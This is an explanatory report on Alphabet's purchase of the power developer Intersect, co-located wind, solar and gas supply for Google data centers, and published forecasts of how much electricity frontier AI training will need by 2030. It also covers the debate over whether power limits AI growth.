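# Alphabet's purchase of Intersect Power and the forecasts that electricity will limit AI scaling

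## What did Alphabet buy, and how does Intersect's way of supplying power work?

In December 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to buy Intersect, a developer that builds power plants beside data centers. Alphabet agreed to pay $4.75 billion in cash and take on Intersect's debt. The purchase closed on 10 March 2026, according to *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026), a notice from Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Alphabet.

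Data centers are buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI models, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. Since 2024, forecasters have argued that a shortage of electricity could be the first thing to slow the growth of AI training. Intersect's business addresses one part of that problem, the long wait to connect new power plants and data centers to the public grid.

### Gigawatts, averages and FLOP

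A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use or supply. It equals 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. *Alphabet to Buy Data Center Partner Intersect for $4.75 Billion* (2025), a Bloomberg story on Energy Connects, estimates that one gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 homes. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the amount of energy supplied by one gigawatt sustained for one hour. Developers usually quote batteries in gigawatt-hours because a battery holds a limited amount of energy.

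A plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce at one moment. Its capacity factor is its average output divided by that maximum. A solar farm's average output is far below its maximum because it produces nothing at night. At an assumed capacity factor of 25 percent, a 640 MW solar farm averages 160 MW over the year. AI chips run day and night, so a gigawatt of solar panels cannot by itself power a one-gigawatt data center, and press reports that set the two figures side by side can mislead.

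Researchers measure AI computation in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The size of a training run, the single long computation that produces a model, is its total FLOP. Chips perform a certain number of operations per unit of electricity, so researchers can convert a forecast from FLOP to gigawatts by assuming a chip efficiency and a length for the run.

### How a plant or a data center joins the grid

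Interconnection is the process a power plant or large user must complete before joining the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) clearly explains the steps, which are roughly the same on every major US grid.

The developer files a request and joins a first-come, first-served queue. The grid operator then simulates the grid at peak demand with the new project attached, finds the lines and equipment that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. After seeing the estimate, the developer decides whether to continue. Almost 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 happened at this stage. If the developer continues, the operator works out the physical connection and sends a second quote. The utility doesn't start work on the upgrades until the developer has accepted that quote and signed an interconnection agreement.

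The median power plant waited less than 20 months for all this in 2005, and 55 months by 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34.2 months, which suggests that studies and negotiation take up more of the wait than building does. This comparison is rough because the two medians may cover different sets of projects.

Part of the delay is self-reinforcing. Developers cannot predict what a connection will cost, so they file speculative requests or request connections for the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can remove upgrades that the operator had assumed in its studies of later projects, which it may then have to redo. In one extreme case that Works in Progress describes, a restudy raised the upgrade bill of a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after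 the project had started operating.

Data centers wait in a separate but similar queue. ERCOT, which operates the grid that provides about 90 percent of Texas's electricity, had 143.5 GW of data centers seeking connection in October 2025. The highest total demand it had ever served was 85.9 GW. The 143.5 GW counts requests, including many for data centers that developers will never build, so it isn't a forecast. It does give a sense of how long the line is for a developer with a real project and customer.

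ERCOT nonetheless moves power plants through its queue faster than any other US operator. Its default rule, "connect and manage", lets a plant start before grid upgrades are finished if the owner accepts that ERCOT may cut its output when the lines are full. Intersect's founder and chief executive, Sheldon Kimber, has called Texas "the Disneyland of energy". The rule, along with the state's wind and sun, helps explain why so much of the company's work is there.

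### Building the plants beside the data center

Intersect's approach, called co-location, is to build wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and sometimes a gas plant on the same land as the data center or next to it. When it is windy or sunny, the turbines and panels can power the computers and charge the batteries. The batteries supply power in the early evening, and gas covers long gaps in wind and solar output, a job the industry calls firming.

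Generating power within a few miles of the data center mainly saves on transmission. The power does not have to pass through congested lines elsewhere, so the project should require fewer grid upgrades, and the local grid needs less new supply. The developer can also build the power plant and the data center on one schedule, whereas a finished data center might otherwise have to wait for a utility to supply it.

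Co-located data centers still need turbines, pipelines and permits, and they usually still need the grid. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, relied less on the grid than most. Its Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site. But xAI planned to switch to grid power once the transmission upgrades were complete and keep the turbines for emergencies. Works in Progress describes such arrangements as temporary, since grid power is more reliable and on average cheaper.

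Google takes a similar view. On a call with investors on 12 November (Alphabet, 2026), its head of energy and power, Amanda Peterson Corio, described behind-the-meter power as a "bridge" that gets a site running sooner where local rules allow it. Behind-the-meter power reaches the user without passing through the public grid. Over the longer term, she said, the grid offers scale, lower cost and diverse supply.

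A Google campus in Armstrong County, Texas, which Intersect did not develop, shows how a data center can need more power than a neighboring plant supplies. Trinetti (2026), in *Google's Goodnight Data Centers*, puts the campus's design capacity at about 1 GW of computing equipment. The campus is partnered with a 265.5 MW wind farm and also relies on 525 MW of approved grid load, which ERCOT can curtail when the grid is under strain. A proposed 933 MW gas plant could supply much of the rest, but questions about its permits and water remained open as of September 2026.

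### From partner to owner

Kimber founded Intersect in 2016 as a conventional developer of solar farms and batteries. The company turned toward data centers in December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Google and the investment fund TPG Rise Climate, according to a June 2026 Power Magazine article on Google's Texas projects. Google and TPG led a funding round of more than $800 million, which gave Google a minority stake. Intersect would build new power plants, and Google would build data centers next to them and buy the power. The partners hoped to prompt $20 billion of investment in renewable power by the end of the decade.

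A year later Alphabet decided to buy the developer outright. One reason may be legal, because utilities often hold a franchise, an exclusive right to sell electricity in their area. Ben Hertz-Shargel of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie told Bloomberg that regulators could decide a third party breaches that right if its plant powers a Google data center, but that Google would not breach it by supplying itself. Latitude Media reported a commercial reason from Caroline Golin, Google's former head of energy, who said a company can now secure an option on power in the United States only by owning it.

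Google's rivals had not copied the move when Latitude Media compared them in June 2026. Amazon had bought individual sites, including Sunstone, an Oregon project with 1.2 GW of solar and 1.2 GW of storage that was ready for construction. Microsoft had mostly signed very large contracts to buy power, among them a 20-year, $16 billion agreement to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island.

### The two sites

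Google and Intersect announced their first joint site in November 2025, in Haskell County, north of Abilene. The power comes from Intersect's Quantum project, which has 640 MW of solar and 1.3 GWh of batteries. (Intersect's *Quantum* page also lists 840 MW, which is probably the panels' rating before their output is converted to alternating current.) The batteries could replace the full solar output for about two hours. Neither company has described a gas plant at Haskell, so the data center will presumably rely on the grid for most of the night.

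Quantum's history also complicates the idea that co-location lets a project skip the queue. The developer of one 374.4 MW part of the project filed its interconnection request in September 2018, according to InfraSure's *Quantum Solar (ERCOT-21INR0207)*, a summary of the queue record. It signed an agreement in October 2023 and proposed to start operating in June 2026, more than seven and a half years after the request. The developer's own pace may explain some of that time, since InfraSure puts a typical ERCOT study at 18 to 30 months. The request was filed six years before Google became a partner, so a good part of what Intersect could offer Google in 2024 was a place it already held in the queue.

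The second site is the Meitner Energy Center in Gray and Roberts Counties, in the Texas Panhandle, which Intersect (2026) announced on 4 June. Here too, the company had started earlier and had been active in the two counties since 2022. Meitner combines more than 1 GW of wind, solar and battery storage with an on-site gas plant. Clean sources are to supply most of the power from the first day, and gas a smaller share.

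Google has not disclosed how much power the Meitner data center will draw or when it will open, but the announcement allows a rough estimate of its demand. If the whole gigawatt were wind and solar with a capacity factor of 35 percent, it would average 350 MW. That would cover more than half of the demand only if the data center averaged less than 700 MW. The announced capacity is "more than" a gigawatt, which would raise this limit, but any storage included in it would lower the limit because batteries generate no power.

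There is little public evidence of progress since June. In the Meitner announcement, Intersect said that it expected Quantum to begin operating that same month and that construction of the Haskell data center had only recently begun. Cleanview's project tracker entry, *Quantum Solar*, lists a 363 MW part of the solar farm as still planned and due in December 2026. If the entry is current, that part has been delayed by six months. On the November call, Corio described Intersect as Google's in-house development team but gave no dates for either site.

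### What changed hands

Alphabet (2025) announced that it would acquire Intersect's staff and "multiple gigawatts" of energy and data center projects, in development or under construction, that came out of Intersect's partnership with Google. Kimber would keep running the company under the Intersect name.

Alphabet did not buy Intersect's operating plants in Texas or any of its California assets, whether operating or in development. An Alphabet spokesperson told Bloomberg that the purchase covered projects already under contract to Google, which leaves out those Intersect was developing for other customers. The assets Alphabet didn't buy went to a separate company, whose investors include Greenbelt Capital Partners, TPG Rise Climate and Climate Adaptive Infrastructure.

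Several press accounts therefore made the purchase look bigger than it was. ITPro's *Google drops $4.75bn on data center and energy firm Intersect*, which drew on a Reuters report, described Alphabet as acquiring $15 billion of assets and mentioned 10.8 GW that Intersect planned to have running or in development by 2028. Both figures describe the whole of Intersect before the split, including operating plants that Alphabet did not buy. Estimates of those plants' capacity vary widely. Hertz-Shargel credited the old company with about 7.5 GW of solar and storage in operation, while the company itself had claimed 2.2 GW of operating solar in January 2024, and Power Magazine gave the same 2.2 GW in 2026.

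The best evidence on what Alphabet did acquire is in its accounts. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, a report that US law requires of listed companies, gives a final price of $5.868 billion and breaks it down as follows:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Property and equipment | 5,129 |
| Goodwill | 2,174 |
| Debt | −1,214 |
| Other net liabilities | −221 |
| Total purchase price | 5,868 |

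The total is about $1.1 billion more than the announced $4.75 billion. Alphabet attributes the final figure to "purchase price adjustments" but does not itemize them. They could include construction spending between the signing and the closing, or the value of the stake Google already held, which accounting rules normally count toward the price. Debt does not explain the gap, because the table subtracts it before arriving at the price.

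The largest item is property and equipment, at $5.1 billion. Most of this is presumably land, equipment and half-built projects such as Quantum, since the deal excluded operating plants. Latitude Media accurately described the deal as a purchase of development capabilities without operating assets, but Alphabet bought much more than a team and permits. The $2.2 billion of goodwill is what Alphabet paid beyond the value of anything it could list separately, and Alphabet attributes it mainly to the benefits it expects from combining the two businesses.

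Finishing the projects will cost money beyond the purchase price. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi raised the forecast for 2026 capital spending by $5 billion, to between $180 billion and $190 billion, to include investment related to Intersect. The purchase price is about 3 percent of what Alphabet expected to spend on buildings, chips and equipment that year.

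## How much electricity did forecasters expect AI training to need?

When Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect, published forecasts of how much power the largest training run in 2030 would need ranged from about 4 GW to 100 GW. Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about how efficient chips will become and how long training runs will last.

### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing, published its estimate in August 2024. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20 percent, so Epoch estimated 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 MW for the cluster.

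Training Llama took about 4e25 FLOP (a 4 followed by 25 zeros). The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold each year, and six more years of that growth would lead to a run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030, 5,000 times larger than Llama's and 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's.

Epoch expected power to grow far more slowly than computation. AI chips had been getting 28 percent more efficient each year, which compounds to about 4 times by 2030. Developers were starting to train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles the operations per watt. Training runs were also getting 20 percent longer each year, so a 2030 run would last about 3 times as long and could use a smaller cluster. Together, these three factors reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing the 5,000-fold growth in computation by 24 gives about 208 times Llama's 27 MW, or 5.6 GW, which Epoch rounded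 to 6 GW.

Longer runs reduce the power a cluster needs at any moment, but not the total energy it uses. On these figures, the 2030 run would use about 200 times as much power as Llama's and about 600 times as much energy. The power estimate is quite sensitive to run length. If developers kept to the 72 days that Llama's training took, the same amount of training in 2030 would need about 17 GW.

Even 6 GW is a lot for one customer. Aluminum smelters need up to about 1 GW, and all US data centers combined used a little over 20 GW on average when Epoch made its estimate. The largest AI data center operating in November 2026 had about 1 GW of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

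### How much power Epoch thought a developer could get

Epoch AI estimated supply separately, starting with a single campus, and thought 1 to 5 GW was likely possible by 2030. The low end matched Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, and the high end matched press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5 GW site. A 5 GW campus could just about complete the 2e29 FLOP run, but only if training lasted more than 300 days.

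Epoch concluded that no power station already planned was likely to serve an on-site data center of more than 3 GW by 2030. At least 27 US power plants were larger than 2.5 GW, but much of their output was probably committed under long-term contracts. Epoch could find only two plants above 3 GW built since 2000, and the more recent one took about five years to build. In a footnote, it acknowledged that a determined company might build its own plants at that scale. Alphabet has since bought Intersect, which could attempt this, although its announced sites are much smaller.

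A developer could also link data centers in several regions and train one model across all of them. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data center. To estimate how much power such a network could have, Epoch made the following calculation:

- US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15 percent growth a year, they would have about 90 GW by 2030.
- Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW of that, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
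- The best-supplied company might hold 33 percent of the AI capacity and put 80 percent of its share into one training run. That is 26 percent of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

This figure is very uncertain, and Epoch gave a range of 2 to 45 GW. One reason is that the 30 GW for AI is the difference between two large forecasts. If total capacity grew by 10 percent a year instead of 15, only about 11 GW would remain for AI, and the largest training run could draw about 3 GW. At 20 percent growth, the largest run could draw about 15 GW.

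Epoch made similar estimates for chips, training data and latency (the unavoidable delay while chips wait for one another's results). The ranges below are 80 percent confidence intervals.

| Constraint | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | Training chips equal to 20 to 400 million H100s | 1e29 to 5e30 |
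| Data | Text, images and video worth 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (short pieces of text) | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | A minimum time for each step of training | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power's range has the lowest minimum and the lowest maximum, and Epoch thought power would probably be the first constraint to limit growth, followed by chips. But Epoch mainly concluded that a 2e29 FLOP run would probably be feasible by 2030, so it expected power to stop growth only beyond that point. The central estimates still leave little room, with 8 GW of supply and 6 GW of demand.

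The supply figures also include only the growth that utilities and analysts were already forecasting. Epoch called this assumption conservative and explained that the grid expands slowly. New transmission lines took about ten years, connecting a plant took about five, and delivery of a transformer took up to two. Epoch did not think cost was the main obstacle, since it expected the power infrastructure for a 2030 training run to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. It suggested that power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and suppliers could add 100 GW if they planned three to five years ahead. Whether power limits AI training before chip production does therefore depends a good deal on how early construction starts.

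### Aschenbrenner's path to 100 gigawatts

Two months before Epoch's estimate, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a far higher projection in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Its chapter on power and chips, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, projects the growth of training clusters from GPT-4 to the end of the decade. He counted chips in H100-equivalents, which express every AI chip as a multiple of one H100.

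| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | 10 MW | $500 million | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Billions | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions | Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | Over $1 trillion | Over 20 percent of US electricity production |

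Aschenbrenner stressed that all of these figures are rough. He thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence, and that the trillion-dollar cluster might train and run the systems that came after it.

Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster needs about 17 times as much power as Epoch's trend run, even though both forecasts have training computation growing about 10,000-fold from GPT-4. Aschenbrenner got all of that growth by enlarging the cluster, to 100 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch got part of it from longer runs and 8-bit numbers. On Epoch's assumptions, each H100-equivalent would draw 425 watts (1,700 watts divided by the fourfold gain in chip efficiency), so a 6 GW run would need about 14 million of them. The difference in chip numbers accounts for a factor of about 7, and power per chip accounts for the remaining factor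 of about 2.4, because Aschenbrenner assumed a flat 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent through 2030.

The flat 1,000 watts looks too high for 2030, given how steadily chips have improved. But Aschenbrenner argued that if efficiency unexpectedly jumped, developers would use just as much power and train larger models. He expected power use to depend on how much companies were willing to spend, while Epoch started from the size of the training run and calculated the power it would need. His 100 GW is better read as an estimate of what a trillion-dollar cluster might consume than as the power needed to continue the trend in FLOP.

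Aschenbrenner, too, called power probably the biggest constraint on supply, but he thought the United States could overcome it with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. He calculated that this gas could generate just under 150 GW continuously, or 250 GW in combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine. Supplying a 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could finish in less than a year if each drilled three a month.

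Aschenbrenner's number of wells seems a bit low. By his figures, 100 GW would require 14 to 24 billion cubic feet of gas a day, depending on the type of plant. At 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well, that means 1,400 to 2,400 wells, which would take 12 to 20 months to drill. This does not weaken his argument much, since he expected building enough turbines to be harder. He estimated that a combined-cycle plant would take two years to build and that 100 GW of them would cost about $100 billion.

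He blamed the remaining barriers on policy, including slow permitting and the climate commitments of governments and technology companies. He wanted the United States to set these aside for national security, because he feared that developers would otherwise build their largest clusters in Middle Eastern autocracies. Epoch was more cautious about gas. It noted that the United States had added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, which gave some precedent for adding dozens of gigawatts a year. But it also noted that the head of NextEra, a large US utility, saw pipeline construction as an obstacle.

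### How the forecasts rose in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Epoch revised its estimate together with EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. Their white paper, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), forecasts that the largest training run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The method is similar to that of 2024, but it works with yearly growth rates:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

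With computation growing 4 times a year, efficiency 1.4 times and run length 1.26 times, power grows about 2.3 times a year, close to the historical rate. For the years to 2030, the paper forecasts that efficiency will improve somewhat faster, by 33 to 52 percent a year including the switch to 8-bit numbers, and that run length will grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year. Power then grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, with a central estimate of 2.6. The paper puts power at around 100 MW in early 2025. Five full years of growth from exactly 100 MW would give 5 to 21 GW, which is more than the paper forecasts, so its forecast seems to start closer to 80 MW. From 80 MW, the central growth rate gives about 10 GW.

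The main reason for the faster growth is that training runs probably can't keep lengthening at the old rate. Many already lasted around 100 days. If a run took longer than 14 or 15 months, a competitor who started later with better chips and methods could finish at the same time with a better model, and competition gives companies reason to stop well before then. EPRI acknowledges that developers who cannot train for longer might accept slower growth in computation instead of building larger clusters, which would keep power closer to its historical trend and the low end of the range.

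The paper also puts the total demand of US AI data centers at about 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. Extrapolating from recent chip sales gives 60 GW, and a very rapid expansion of chip production gives 70 GW. The estimate is 50 GW if the largest cloud companies keep increasing their investment by 40 percent a year, and 30 GW if that growth slows to 5 percent. These last four estimates assume that the United States keeps half of the world's AI capacity.

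These forecasts are of demand, and EPRI and Epoch did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power. They wrote that it was unclear whether 10 GW training runs would be feasible by 2030, even across several sites. The white paper therefore cannot confirm Epoch's earlier claim that power would be the first constraint on AI scaling. It does make that outcome more plausible, because the middle of the new demand range is above the 8 GW that Epoch had thought one developer could obtain.

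The 2026 updates mostly raised the forecasts again. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote that frontier training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, and that US AI data centers could demand 100 GW, about twice the white paper's figure. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, so a 10 GW run would need several plants and probably several sites. In October 2025, Epoch researchers had outlined a run of that size spread across a dozen sites and thousands of kilometers. They expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, according to *AI energy use*, Epoch AI's list of its research.

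Forecasts for US data centers of all kinds have risen too. In February, EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) projected that they would use 380 to 790 terawatt-hours in 2030 (an average of 43 to 90 GW), or 9 to 17 percent of US electricity. EPRI's projections were about 60 percent higher than its 2024 projections, mainly because companies had announced or started so many new projects. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, or 59 to 96 GW on average. Ostrovsky's 100 GW for AI alone is above both ranges, though the gap would be smaller if that figure refers to peak capacity, which data centers rarely use in full.

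### What Intersect's plants could train

Epoch AI calculated that 5 GW could support a training run of about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days, assuming 8-bit numbers and 2030 chips four times as efficient as the H100. At that rate, 1 GW of continuous power could support about 1.4e28 FLOP in 100 days, or 4e28 in 300 days. The 100-day run on 1 GW would be about 700 times the size of GPT-4's, but only 7 percent of the 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch projected for 2030. With H100s, the same power would support about a quarter as much training.

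Quantum, the solar and battery project at Google's Haskell County site, supplies much less than a continuous gigawatt. Intersect reports that the project began operating in June 2026, although Cleanview's tracker still lists part of it as planned. Its 640 MW of solar would average about 160 MW at a 25 percent capacity factor, Epoch's rule of thumb. A sunny Texas site may do better, but at 30 percent the average would still be only 192 MW.

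An average of 160 MW is less than 3 percent of the 6 GW run, so a developer would need about 37 projects like Quantum to supply it. But 160 MW is roughly the power of a leading training cluster in 2025. xAI used about 4e26 FLOP to train Grok 3 at a data center with a peak capacity of around 150 MW, according to EPRI. With the more efficient chips Epoch expected by 2030, 160 MW could support about 2e27 FLOP in 100 days, five times as much as Grok 3 used.

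Quantum's batteries could supply a steady 160 MW for about eight hours, which is too short to cover a winter night or several cloudy days.

Meitner, Intersect's second site for Google, should supply more power than the first. If its wind and solar plants averaged 350 MW, they could support a training run of about 5e27 FLOP over 100 days. Excluding Meitner's gas plant, the two sites together would average about 510 MW, less than a tenth of the power needed for the 6 GW run.

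## Has electricity limited the growth of AI computing so far?

Difficulty getting electricity has delayed individual data centers, but as of late 2026 it had not visibly slowed the overall growth of AI computing. Capacity probably grew faster than Epoch AI's 2024 power estimates allowed for. Analysts still disagree about whether electricity is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits growth, because nobody can observe how fast capacity would have grown with unlimited power.

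### Three views of the shortage

CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest claim. Its *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which seems to date from early 2025, calls electricity the tightest constraint on US computing. Its main evidence is that developers choose sites by how soon they can get power. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, they face waits of up to seven years. CSIS also reports that the largest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already had. Companies do not publish counts of their idle chips, which would settle much of the dispute.

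Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, according to Works in Progress. When OpenAI's Sam Altman was asked what would do most to speed up the supply of computing, he answered "Electrons," according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*.

CSIS traces the shortage to a change in the mix of power plants. US nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 GW, but much of the growth was wind and solar, which grid operators can rely on less when demand peaks. For those periods, PJM, the largest US grid operator, credits a coal plant with 84 percent of its nameplate capacity, a gas plant with 78 percent, onshore wind with 34 percent and solar with 13 percent. By those ratings, the country's dependable capacity has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. CSIS concludes that the country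 has effectively no dependable capacity to spare, and every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

Works in Progress blames grid connection and denies that there is an energy shortage. In 2024, 42 percent of capacity on ERCOT, the main Texas grid, went unused half the time. In PJM's territory, electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion at a 2025 auction to reserve future capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress estimates that the bill would have been 63 percent lower if the grid had connected 30 percent of the renewable projects waiting five years or more.

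CSIS counts capacity during the few hours of highest demand, while Works in Progress looks at the rest of the year, so their positions are closer than they sound. But Works in Progress also reports that PJM could not buy enough capacity in 2025 to meet its projected needs, and that ERCOT forecasts a shortfall for summer 2028. That looks like a shortage of generation as well as connections, at least until the queues clear. Niskanen Center's *The Arithmetic of Availability* estimates that about 118 GW of extra capacity will be available at peak times by 2030, which would be enough only if demand growth is at the low end of forecasts.

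Epoch AI, by contrast, has moved toward the view that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Its researchers Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued this in a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch in July 2026, agreed that US supply will "probably" keep up with data centers. Energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power too. As an example of speed, Ostrovsky cites xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

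This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when Epoch expected power to constrain training first, but the two views are compatible. Epoch based its 2024 ranking on forecasts of ordinary grid growth, and it already thought that a developer who paid for new plants early could get more power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* later applied this reasoning to a hypothetical national project and concluded that chips would limit it before power did.

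Ostrovsky also points out that US electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed roughly flat after 2000. This is weaker evidence because demand barely grew in those years, so suppliers had little to respond to. Recent price increases have varied by region. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Prices rose much less in Texas, which has also attracted many data centers.

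### What power costs next to chips

The idea that money can solve the problem is based on a calculation Epoch AI made in 2024. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1,700 watts. Building enough gas-fired capacity to supply it would cost about $1,500, or $4,000 with carbon capture, and running the plant would cost about $2,000 more. With carbon capture, power would add 20 percent to the cost of the chip.

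Epoch expected this share to reach 40 percent by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient. A dollar spent on chips in 2030 should buy eight times as much computing as in 2024, and each operation should take a quarter of the power. Each dollar's worth of chips will therefore need twice as much power.

The 20 percent figure is somewhat low for a chip that stays in use for years. At the 17 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch assumed, $2,000 buys about 290 days of electricity. Electricity for four years of continuous use would cost about $10,000, a third of the price of the chip. Even that would hardly deter a company that had already decided to buy the chips.

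Waiting a year for power can cost far more than building a plant to supply it. One gigawatt supplies about 590,000 H100s, which would have cost nearly $18 billion in 2024. If the price of computing halves every two years, those chips lose about 30 percent of their value in a year, or roughly $5 billion, even if they sit unused. A gas plant big enough to run them would cost about $900 million without carbon capture.

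Alphabet agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, about what a company would lose by leaving a gigawatt of H100s idle for a year. The price is also a small part of Alphabet's capital spending for 2026. A company can reduce the loss from idle chips by ordering them later, but then it falls behind competitors that have electricity.

Spending more on power helps less when equipment manufacturers are already at capacity. According to CSIS, the main makers of gas turbines already had orders stretching past 2028, so a new gas plant was unlikely to run before 2030, even though building one can take as little as a year. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that waits for large transformers have grown from months to years and that turbines are even scarcer. A rich buyer can outbid others for an early delivery, but the total supply of turbines won't grow until manufacturers expand. Epoch's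 cost argument therefore works better for one company than for the whole industry.

Developers have nonetheless been building power plants quickly. They added 53 GW of large-scale US capacity in 2025 and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to Wolf Street's *Whoosh Goes Demand for Electricity* (2026), which cites government data. These figures are for maximum output, and more than half of the 2026 total is solar. Under PJM's rating, 43 GW of solar counts as less than 6 GW toward meeting peak demand.

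Existing plants could also run for more hours. They do so in the high-demand scenario of Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), in which equipment shortages, queues and permitting keep most of the new plants needed from opening by 2030. US coal plants have some room to run more, since they produced only 42 percent of their maximum output in 2023. But many of them are old, and running them harder means expensive repairs are needed sooner.

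The other way to use existing capacity is for data centers to cut their demand at peak times. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centers reduced their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. If this estimate is roughly right, CSIS is wrong that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of new plants.

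But the cuts have to come in exactly the hours when the grid is under strain, and training normally needs steady power. Large users also have little reason to volunteer, since CSIS's *Power Access for AI* found no framework that rewards them for cutting demand when power is scarce. Google has accepted a similar arrangement for the grid power at Goodnight, its campus in Armstrong County, Texas.

### What companies had built by late 2026

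Epoch AI estimated that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity in the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, as EPRI assumed in its forecasts, the country had about 15 GW. Epoch's 2024 analysis started from 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023 and allowed for 30 GW in the United States by 2030, or growth of 47 percent a year. Growth from 3 GW to 15 GW by the end of 2025 would mean that capacity more than doubled each year.

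This comparison is rough, because the counts use different methods and EPRI put US demand at only about 5 GW in 2025. But chip sales also suggest fast growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Chips become roughly 40 percent more efficient each year, so the electric power needed to run each new batch has grown by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

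The largest sites have grown faster still. Since mid-2024 the record for a single data center has doubled every ten months in power and every seven months in computing. That is growth of 2.3 times a year in power and 3.3 times in computing, and better chips account for the difference. Epoch AI published the following record-holders and projections in June 2026:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Status in June 2026 |
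|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | Built |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | Built |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | Built |
| July 2026 | SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | Projected |
| October 2027 | Google Goodnight | 2.0 million | Projected |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | Projected |

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that the largest cluster would reach 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW in 2026, which was very close to what happened. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center, so it had presumably passed Prometheus's 760,000 H100-equivalents and may well have reached the projected 1.1 million. The largest site by power had about 1 GW of computing equipment that month.

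His next step, 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW in 2028, looks harder to reach. If recent trends continue, a single site would have that much computing around the middle of 2028 but would not draw 10 GW until 2029. The sites Epoch had identified by June reach only 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, so meeting even the computing target depends on companies expanding their plans or on sites Epoch had not yet found.

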